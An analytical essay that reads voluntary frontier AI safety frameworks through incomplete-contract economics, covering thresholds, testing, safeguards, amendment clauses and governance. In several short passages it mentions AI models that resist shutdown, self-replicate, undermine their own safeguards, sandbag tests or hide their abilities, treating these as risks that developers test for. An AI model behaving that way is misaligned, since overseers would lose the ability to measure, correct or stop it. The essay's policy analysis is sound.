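# Voluntary frontier safety frameworks as incomplete contracts

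## Frontier safety frameworks and the idea of an incomplete contract

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers, what protections it will add if the tests find any, and when it will hold a model back. Developers write these documents themselves and publish them on their own websites. The best known are the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, from Anthropic, which makes Claude; the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most developers worry about the same few possible causes of severe harm: help with biological or chemical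 weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

No statute required the first frameworks, though legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. In a framework, a developer makes a promise but leaves much to be settled later. Lawyers and economists have long studied such agreements, which they call incomplete contracts. Their findings may not apply to a promise that a company makes to the public at large, and whether they do depends on what the frameworks contain.

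### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorted the contents of twelve published frameworks into nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five parts are enough to see how a framework works: a threshold, a way of testing whether a model has reached it, safeguards, someone who decides, and a clause on changing the framework.

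A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would call for more protection. The three developers set roughly similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's covers a system that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI refers to help for "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind refers to "uplift" for people with low to medium resources.

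It is hard to tell whether a model has reached such a line, because nobody can run the real experiment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea behind these frameworks in 2023, described that experiment in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. One group of determined amateurs would get basic equipment and the AI model, a second group would get only the equipment, and researchers would see which group managed to produce the weapon. Developers instead run substitute tests, mostly sets of questions that are easier than the real task, reasoning that a model that fails these would fail the real task too. OpenAI pairs automated tests with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the danger level, so that it has warning if a model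 might reach that level before the next full assessment.

Safeguards come in two main kinds. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from thieves who could strip out any restrictions. Others stop users from getting dangerous help by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or monitoring accounts. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to stop, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

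The people who make decisions under these frameworks all work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Both bodies must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

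The last clause covers changes to the framework itself, and METR found that all twelve developers had written one. Under Anthropic's clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the updated version to its corporate governance bodies.

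### If this capability, then that safeguard

In the Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky calls the core sentence of a framework an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does.

OpenAI's clause on biological and chemical weapons is an example of this if-then form. The condition is that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it counts help as meaningful only if it goes beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model that meets this condition has reached the level OpenAI calls High. OpenAI must then keep the model under security controls that meet its High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse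 that meet the same standard before it releases the model outside the company.

The level above High, called Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological agent from start to finish without human intervention once someone connected it to the right equipment. OpenAI has not yet written the safeguards for this level. Its framework instead requires a halt to further development at that level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This default is strict, but OpenAI can end it by specifying those safeguards itself.

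Karnofsky points out that people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same conditional commitment, since the first group expects it to bring real precautions soon and the second expects it to require little more than running some tests. The conditions are also no longer remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that the models had crossed a threshold.

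### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It worked with METR on the text (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026), and METR published a general proposal for such policies later that month. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describes this promise and the later changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024.

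Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined afterwards. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

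In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework, the fourth being Magic, a startup that builds coding models. By December 2025, METR counted twelve, with the addition of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared during 2025. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were still in default ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on the user's own device. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to honour the commitment, which is fair, though the Seoul text set no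 penalty for such a failure.

The companies that adopted frameworks early have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 to 3.4, and Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of its framework. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that version too.

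### A contract with the price left open

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. The promisor makes a promise and the promisee receives it; in most contracts each side is both. English and American courts also look for consideration, meaning something the promisee gives in exchange. This is usually money, but it can also be goods, work or a promise in return. Someone who promises a gift gets no consideration, so the recipient ordinarily cannot sue if the promise is broken.

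A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every situation that may arise. For example, a mill might agree to deliver flour to a bakery every week for five years, but settle the price each January because neither side can predict what wheat will cost. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete to some degree. Drafting a term for every harvest, strike and war would cost more than it saved, and no one would think of some situations.

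Suppose also that the contract calls for flour "of good baking quality". The baker knows within days that a delivery is poor, and the miller may know it too, but this is hard to prove to a judge. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to an outside judge, and a term that depends on an unverifiable fact is hard to enforce even when both sides know the truth. The parties could instead specify a minimum protein content. A laboratory test could then settle any dispute, but protein is only part of what the baker cares about.

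Now wheat doubles in price and the miller wants to deliver less. If the baker, to whom the miller made the promise, agrees to the change, perhaps in return for a longer contract, the two have renegotiated. If the miller announces smaller deliveries without the baker's agreement, that is a unilateral revision, a change by the promisor alone. Under an ordinary supply contract, the baker could treat it as a breach.

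*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this theory to a different problem, getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. In a safety framework, a company makes the promise, which is closer to the kind of case the theory was developed to explain.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

A developer drafting a framework cannot foresee the details of future models, just as the miller cannot foresee those of the wheat in year four. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on what protections safety will then require. Google DeepMind's framework likewise lets it wait to choose specific protections until a model reaches the level in question. Neither is a sign of bad faith, since a developer that had fixed every test in 2023 would now be running some useless ones.

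Verifiability is also a problem for safety frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may know whether a set of safeguards is good enough, but the standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an outsider with only a published summary would struggle to prove that they do not. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that because thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, a developer can justify its chosen pace of deployment while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Numbers would help, but a benchmark score, like the miller's protein figure, is easy to prove and may not measure what matters, which in this case is the danger.

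The comparison with a contract becomes strained when one asks who the other party is. OpenAI writes that it wants "the public, governments, and our industry peers" to be able to trust in its adherence to the framework, but none of them signed anything or paid for the promise. Some people do rely on what developers publish. Legislators have modelled statutes on the frameworks, and employees or customers may have chosen a company partly for its safety policy. Rival developers also have a stake, because one company's precautions do less good if the others take none. Reliance can matter in law even when nothing was given in exchange for the promise, but it does not give any of these people the right to refuse a change to the framework.

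The Seoul commitments come closest to having a counterparty, since the companies made them in front of governments. But the governments gave nothing in return, and signatories could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained why. Each company also remained free to set its own thresholds.

A framework therefore resembles a public notice in which a company promises to stop selling a product if it fails a safety test. Customers may rely on that promise when they buy, but the company can still withdraw or reword it. The amendment clauses in the frameworks give developers similar freedom. Anthropic's requires a board vote and a public log, which slows a change and makes it visible, but no one outside the company's own structure has to agree.

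A second difficulty is that frameworks mix promises with other kinds of statements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The version now in force separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It also describes a further set of published goals as "not hard commitments". OpenAI (2026) instead puts its account of how it meets legal requirements in a separate document. Readers have to work out which statements are promises before they can judge whether a developer has kept them.

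Contract theory is still useful because it separates questions that complaints about vagueness treat as one. A gap may be sensible, given how little anyone knew at the time of drafting, and still give too much power to whoever fills it. A clear term may be worthless if nobody outside the developer can check the facts it depends on. The theory also shows what the missing counterparty would have done. When the miller wants to make smaller deliveries, the baker can refuse, so the miller has to offer something in return. For a framework to hold, something else has to deter the developer from weakening it, such as a statute, a board, the staff, or customers who leave. Where none of them does, an economist would expect the developer to keep the demanding terms only until they begin to constrain it.

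## What the frameworks leave open and why

The frameworks now in force at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave five questions open: how to measure a threshold, how to test for it, which safeguards to apply, how good the safeguards must be, and how to settle whatever is still unclear. These gaps have different causes. Nobody yet knows how to close some of them, while a developer could close others quickly.

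### Five kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a threshold with no measure attached. Google DeepMind sets its threshold for cyberattacks at a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale, but the definition has no figure for how much uplift is sufficient. By contrast, one of OpenAI's definitions of its highest level of AI self-improvement is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but their disagreements would mostly be about dates.

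A published threshold can also be vaguer than the one the developer uses. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it kept a list of capabilities that would call for stronger protection. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Withholding the list from the public is reasonable, since would-be attackers might learn from it which kinds of help matter most, but it also prevents the public from checking decisions against the list.

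Sometimes the developer has not yet designed the test. OpenAI's Research Categories are dangers that it studies but does not yet track formally, and some of these "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". They include models that replicate themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI has a fallback for some of them, such as assuming a conservative upper bound on a model's abilities if it finds sandbagging. But a danger has to be measurable before OpenAI will make it a Tracked Category, the group that has thresholds and mandatory safeguards, so a danger without a test stays outside the strictest part of the framework. For self-replication, the potential response that OpenAI lists is to convert the category into a tracked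 one.

Safeguards are often missing too. Google DeepMind writes that its specific protections "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". A T/CCL is either a Critical Capability Level, the threshold for severe harm, or a Tracked Capability Level, the threshold for significant but less severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, using a numbered scale for protecting model weights developed by RAND, a research organisation. However, it adopts only the goals of each RAND level, not the concrete measures listed under them. OpenAI prints several pages of example safeguards but warns readers not to take them as "a definitive checklist", and it has specified none for its Critical thresholds.

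Where a framework requires safeguards, it usually sets a standard that calls for judgement. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind's must bring it to an "acceptable level". Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". At its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it at this threshold, but firmly commits to it only in circumstances that depend on its rivals.

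The developers admit that the wording of their frameworks leaves room for judgment. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and Google DeepMind writes that "our assessments will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's finding on whether a model has reached a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", even though OpenAI fixes in advance the automated test scores that would suggest it has.

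Finally, a framework may leave a question for a person or group to decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model at all. Such clauses formally close every other gap, because someone always has the authority to answer, but they don't help outsiders predict the answer.

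### Gaps that honest parties leave

Jean Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts: Where Do We Stand?* (1999) names the three obstacles the miller and the baker faced: events nobody foresees, terms that cost too much to write, and facts a court cannot verify.

Lack of foresight explains the missing tests well. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) noted that the analogy with laboratory biosafety levels fails at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels covered systems that nobody had built. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to act on parts of the policy before it could reasonably write the rest.

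The effort of describing every case in advance does more to explain why the frameworks leave safeguards unspecified. The right protections for a model depend on who can use it, how widely the developer releases it, what rival models already offer, and how often people have tried to misuse similar systems. Google DeepMind lists all of these as factors. It could in principle write a clause for each combination, but most would never arise.

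The thresholds without measures are mainly a problem of verification, as Anthropic's safety buffer shows. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would set its tests to trigger while a model was still about six times short of the dangerous level in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that the model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It would test after every fourfold increase so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two tests. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. The figure was easy to specify, but nobody could show whether a given model was six times short of danger or only twice.

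*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, gives a reason to doubt that lack of foresight explains most of the gaps, even though the future of AI is hard to predict. Suppose the miller and the baker cannot describe the flours that new strains of wheat will yield in year four, but can put odds on what such a flour would be worth to the baker and what it would cost the miller. They can write the contract in terms of those values and add the physical description once the flour exists. Each side then reports what has happened, under a procedure that they fixed at the start and that makes a false report unprofitable. Under Maskin and Tirole's assumptions, the two do as well as if they had been able to describe every flour in advance.

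The result has conditions, and Oliver Hart and John Moore objected in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that such procedures can fail when the parties are free to renegotiate the outcome. Still, it shows that an inability to describe the future does not by itself make a contract poor. A developer that cannot say what its models will be able to do in 2029 could still promise a ceiling on the risk it imposes, such as a maximum yearly probability of causing a thousand deaths. But the procedure also requires a second party who knows the truth and can contradict a false report, and a developer that reports its own risk has no such party.

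Legal scholars have studied the choice between a broad standard, such as "strong argument", and precise rules, such as a list of controls. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) divides the cost of a contract into a front end, negotiation and drafting, and a back end, disputes and litigation. A precise rule costs more to draft but less to enforce, and it fits poorly when circumstances change. A broad standard such as "best efforts" is cheap to draft and lets a court decide in hindsight what the promisor should have done. Since most contracts never reach a court, parties often do well to save on drafting and accept higher costs in the rare event of litigation.

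Anthropic has moved from rules to standards for reasons similar to those Scott and Triantis describe. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to safeguards, saying it has found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

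In an ordinary contract, though, a party that saves effort by drafting vague terms must later accept a disinterested judge's reading of them. A developer that writes "strong argument” into its own framework also decides whether its argument is strong, so it saves the effort without having to accept anyone else's reading. Anthropic seems to see the difficulty, since it writes that the best way to apply its recommendations would be for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate.

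### Gaps that suit the drafter

The parties left the gaps discussed so far because filling them was hard. Economists have also studied parties who could fill a gap but prefer not to.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner describe a "penalty default", in which the law fills a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party will fill the gap itself. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits, since they were not a loss that both sides would have had in mind. This rule gives a miller with unusual losses a reason to tell the carrier about them in advance. If carriers had to pay for all such losses, the miller might keep quiet, because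 a carrier who knew would charge more.

Like the informed miller, a developer knows better than anyone what its next model will probably be able to do. If a threshold is vague, the developer can keep that knowledge to itself and decide later what the threshold meant. The matching penalty default would be a halt that lasts until the developer has filled the gap. OpenAI's halt at its Critical levels is a default of this kind.

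Kathryn Spier argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992) that a party may also leave out a useful clause because asking for it would give the wrong impression. A miller who insists on a term about broken millstones makes the baker wonder about the millstones. Similarly, the first developer to publish a detailed plan for a model that escapes its control might look as if it expects an escape. Applying this idea to AI is conjecture, and the effect could be the opposite, since some customers would take a detailed plan as a sign of competence.

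Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston's *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) gives the most favourable account of deliberate vagueness. It shows that when one part of a bargain cannot be verified, leaving another part open can be best, even if a court could enforce that part. Suppose a baker can tell a miller's good flour from bad but cannot prove the difference. If their contract fixes the weekly order, the baker cannot respond to bad flour. If it leaves the quantity open, the baker can order less, which gives the miller a reason to supply good flour. The ambiguity helps because it gives freedom to the person who needs to respond to poor performance. In a frontier safety framework, that freedom belongs to the developer, whose own performance is in doubt, so Bernheim and Whinston's argument does little to justify vagueness there.

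### The promise to define the next level

In September 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4, the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, undefined but set a deadline for defining it. It placed its own models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 in some detail, but said that any definition of ASL-4 written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It wrote instead, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". It would define the ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models, and so on for higher levels.

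Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic made the promise broader, committing to define ASL-4 itself by the time it reached ASL-3. The section on ASL-3 security required a definition of the dangerous capabilities and procedures for detecting early signs of them. Anthropic warned that detection might be difficult because a model at that level might understand enough to hide its abilities from some tests. Anthropic wanted to always have guardrails in place for the next model without having to define every level at the outset.

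This was unusually good drafting. Anthropic admitted what it did not know, and it tied the missing work to an event that would show whether the work had been done. The text also included a penalty default. If tests showed that a model was close to a level Anthropic had not yet defined, the company was to stop training until it had defined the level and put its security measures in place.

Anthropic removed its general promise after one version, when it rewrote the policy in October 2024 so that an ASL referred to a set of safeguards instead of a class of model. It did not include the removal in the list of changes at the end. In its place, Anthropic made a narrower promise to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and to assess any model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. This promise covered thresholds rather than tests, and was due by deployment rather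 than before training.

Anthropic openly withdrew the original commitment in version 2.1, of 31 March 2025. It wrote in the changelog that the commitment "would add unnecessary complexity" and that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. In the same version, it partly did what the original commitment had called for by adding a higher threshold for weapons development and splitting the threshold for AI research into two.

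The stated reason is true, but it supports rewording the promise much better than dropping it. A model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in AI research, so one ladder of levels for all dangers was probably a mistake. However, the policy still had a lower and a higher threshold within each danger: CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for weapons, and AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 for research. Anthropic could have promised to design the tests for the higher threshold before training a model that reached the lower one. The replacement is also far weaker, because a company can reconsider a list without changing anything.

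In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that day, reported that the company had not met the requirement in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that the policy then in force did define thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which that policy did not include. Anthropic planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards for the higher weapons threshold "in a future update", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

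Anthropic did not violate the policy in force that May. Whether it violated the 2023 policy is less certain than Obsolete's headline suggests. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was past the ASL-3 threshold, but it had not found that it was. It also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections, so it must have had some way of assessing the model against that level. However, the original deadline was the start of training, and an assessment before release does not show that Anthropic had designed its tests before training began.

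### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Three frameworks are a small sample, and they come from companies with large safety teams. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They later revised the study. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm commitments such as "we will" higher scores than discretionary language such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings, another did it for governance, and two more checked the results for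 consistency.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
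| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best clause from any developer | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

In the last row, Stelling and colleagues add up the highest score that any developer earned on each criterion, as if one framework had earned them all. That framework would score 54%, three times the median, using only clauses that companies have already published.

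By that measure the weakest area is risk analysis, where even the best clauses together reach only 39%. Part of the reason is that developers hardly ever state how much risk they are prepared to accept. No company scored as much as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most frameworks rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Maskin and Tirole's argument suggests that a developer could set a ceiling on risk without foreseeing particular capabilities. The median score is slightly lower for identifying risks than for analysing them, mainly because companies test for dangers they have already named. None scored above 10% on having a process for discovering new ones. Stelling and colleagues also found the plans for a loss of control over AI systems badly underdeveloped, with open research questions in place of safeguards.

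The study reliably measures how much each company had put in writing, which is what matters for the question of gaps, but its scores need careful interpretation. The criteria describe an ideal that young companies in a young field could hardly have reached, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. The method gives credit for a commitment even if its threshold is far too high. It also ignores practice, so a careless company with a full document can score higher than a careful one with a thin document. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced with a very different text in February 2026.

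### Telling uncertainty from evasion

A developer that does not know what to write can produce exactly the same sentence as one that would rather not say. An observer has a few ways to tell the two developers apart, but none is conclusive.

The most obvious way to explain a gap is to ask whether filling it would take knowledge that nobody has. In the analysis of risks, the best clauses score 22 percentage points above the median, and both scores are low, as one would expect if the whole field were short of methods. In governance the difference is 55 points. A company can name the person who can stop a release without forecasting AI capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies can borrow such arrangements from other industries. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

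Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which came out after the study first appeared, now has a section on governance. It describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" without identifying who holds them. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, though it judges the update an improvement overall. Scientific uncertainty cannot explain a gap like this. There may be other innocent explanations. The details may be in internal documents, for instance, or lawyers may have advised against a public promise that could later be used in court. But a company that gives the legal explanation is admitting that it wanted to avoid being bound.

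Agreeing to halt while the gap stays open takes little from a developer that expects to have its tests ready in time, but a lot from one that wants flexibility. Willingness to accept such a penalty default is therefore some evidence of good faith, though the evidence is weaker if the developer can easily delete the default. Anthropic accepted one in 2023 and removed it before it had imposed any burden on the company that outsiders could see.

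The timing of changes to a framework can also be revealing. As a danger gets closer, a developer that is learning should make its framework more precise, because it has better tests and a real model to try them on. A loss of precision just as a model arrives is therefore suspicious. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework came out in August, and according to Stelling and colleagues it no longer included the thresholds.

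Even this pattern can have an honest explanation, because a company often learns that it set a threshold in the wrong place only when a model crosses it and seems harmless. Anthropic's first policy would have required ASL-3 protections for a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. A year later, Anthropic concluded that abilities at that level did not call for such protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Whether a rule is bad or merely inconvenient, the developer finds out at the same moment and has the same reason to rewrite it. Outsiders can at best check whether the developer's explanation covers everything it removed. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise about the next level covered only part of that promise, and Stelling and colleagues found that several revisions across the industry came with no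 clear justification.

When a framework relies on a standard of judgement, such as "strong argument", readers cannot tell in advance whether the developer means to apply it strictly or leniently. The difference appears only when the developer has to decide about an actual model, in a risk report that may be redacted before the public sees it. The wording also would not reveal a later change of intent. A developer can leave a gap in good faith in 2023 and find it convenient in 2026, when a rival is ahead and someone else is making the decision.

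## Who fills the gaps and when a promise is renegotiated

When a new model raises a question that a framework leaves open, somebody has to answer it. A residual control right is economists' term for the right to decide whatever an agreement does not settle. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart define owning something as holding these rights over it. A contract can list particular rights, such as a baker's right to use a miller's storehouse on Tuesdays, and the owner keeps all the others.

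A developer owns its models, so without a framework it would make every decision about them. It could use a framework to give some of these decisions to outsiders, for example by letting a regulator set a threshold or an auditor stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not done this, and their frameworks mostly divide the decisions among people inside the company.

### Why control matters to people who lack it

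Grossman and Hart focus mainly on the effort people make before any dispute arises. One of their examples is the client list an insurance agent builds up. If the insurance company owns the list, it can send someone else to those clients, so the agent has less reason to look after them. The company has less reason to spend money attracting clients if the agent owns the list and could take them to a competitor. Control should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more and is harder to write into a contract. Grossman and Hart use this to explain why independent agents are more common in fire and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent, than in life insurance.

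This gives some support to the present arrangement. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else and does much of the safety research on them, so there is a good case for letting it choose the tests. But Grossman and Hart count only the gains and losses of the people who make the contract, which leaves out anyone who might die in an attack that a model made easier. The developer's expertise is a much weaker reason for letting it decide how much risk to accept than for letting it decide how to measure that risk.

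In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extend the theory to people who own nothing, such as employees. In their example, a chef can produce meals worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht and only by making an effort that costs the chef 100. If the yacht's skipper owns it, all three have to agree before anyone benefits. An equal split gives the chef 80, so the chef does not make the effort. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, and only the chef and the tycoon share the 240. The chef then gets 120 and makes the effort.

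Safety researchers and government institutes can invest in work whose value depends on what a developer later decides. A researcher might spend two years on a test that is useful only while the developer keeps a certain threshold. An institute might train staff to check safeguards that the developer could replace the following spring. Neither can prevent the change, so both have a reason to prefer work that would be useful whatever the developer decides.

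### Who can change the text

The three developers distribute the rights quite differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision on a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who proposes changes to the framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified |
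| Who decides on changes | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or designate, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Public notice that the amendment clause requires | New version and change log by the effective date | None | None |

Anthropic's procedure is the most demanding of the three, because the people who propose a change cannot adopt it themselves. The policy's web page also provides marked-up comparisons of recent versions, so readers can check the company's summary against the text. However, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for proposing updates, interpreting the policy, approving decisions about models, checking major contracts against the policy and receiving reports of violations. Staff can report to someone else instead, and if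 the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member.

The Trust has more power over decisions about models than over decisions about the policy. A risk report that relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models needs the Trust's approval, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. As the policy is written, the board could therefore remove the approval requirement even if the Trust objected. The Trust's power to appoint directors makes this less likely, but that power takes effect slowly.

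The amendment clause does not cover some of Anthropic's most concrete plans, which are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but neither has to approve changes. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it, and to discuss changes and missed goals in its risk reports.

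At OpenAI, amendments go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive or a designate, as decisions about models do. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course, but the clause does not require a vote before the change takes effect. The chief executive or designate also appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may decide without it, because, as OpenAI explains, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

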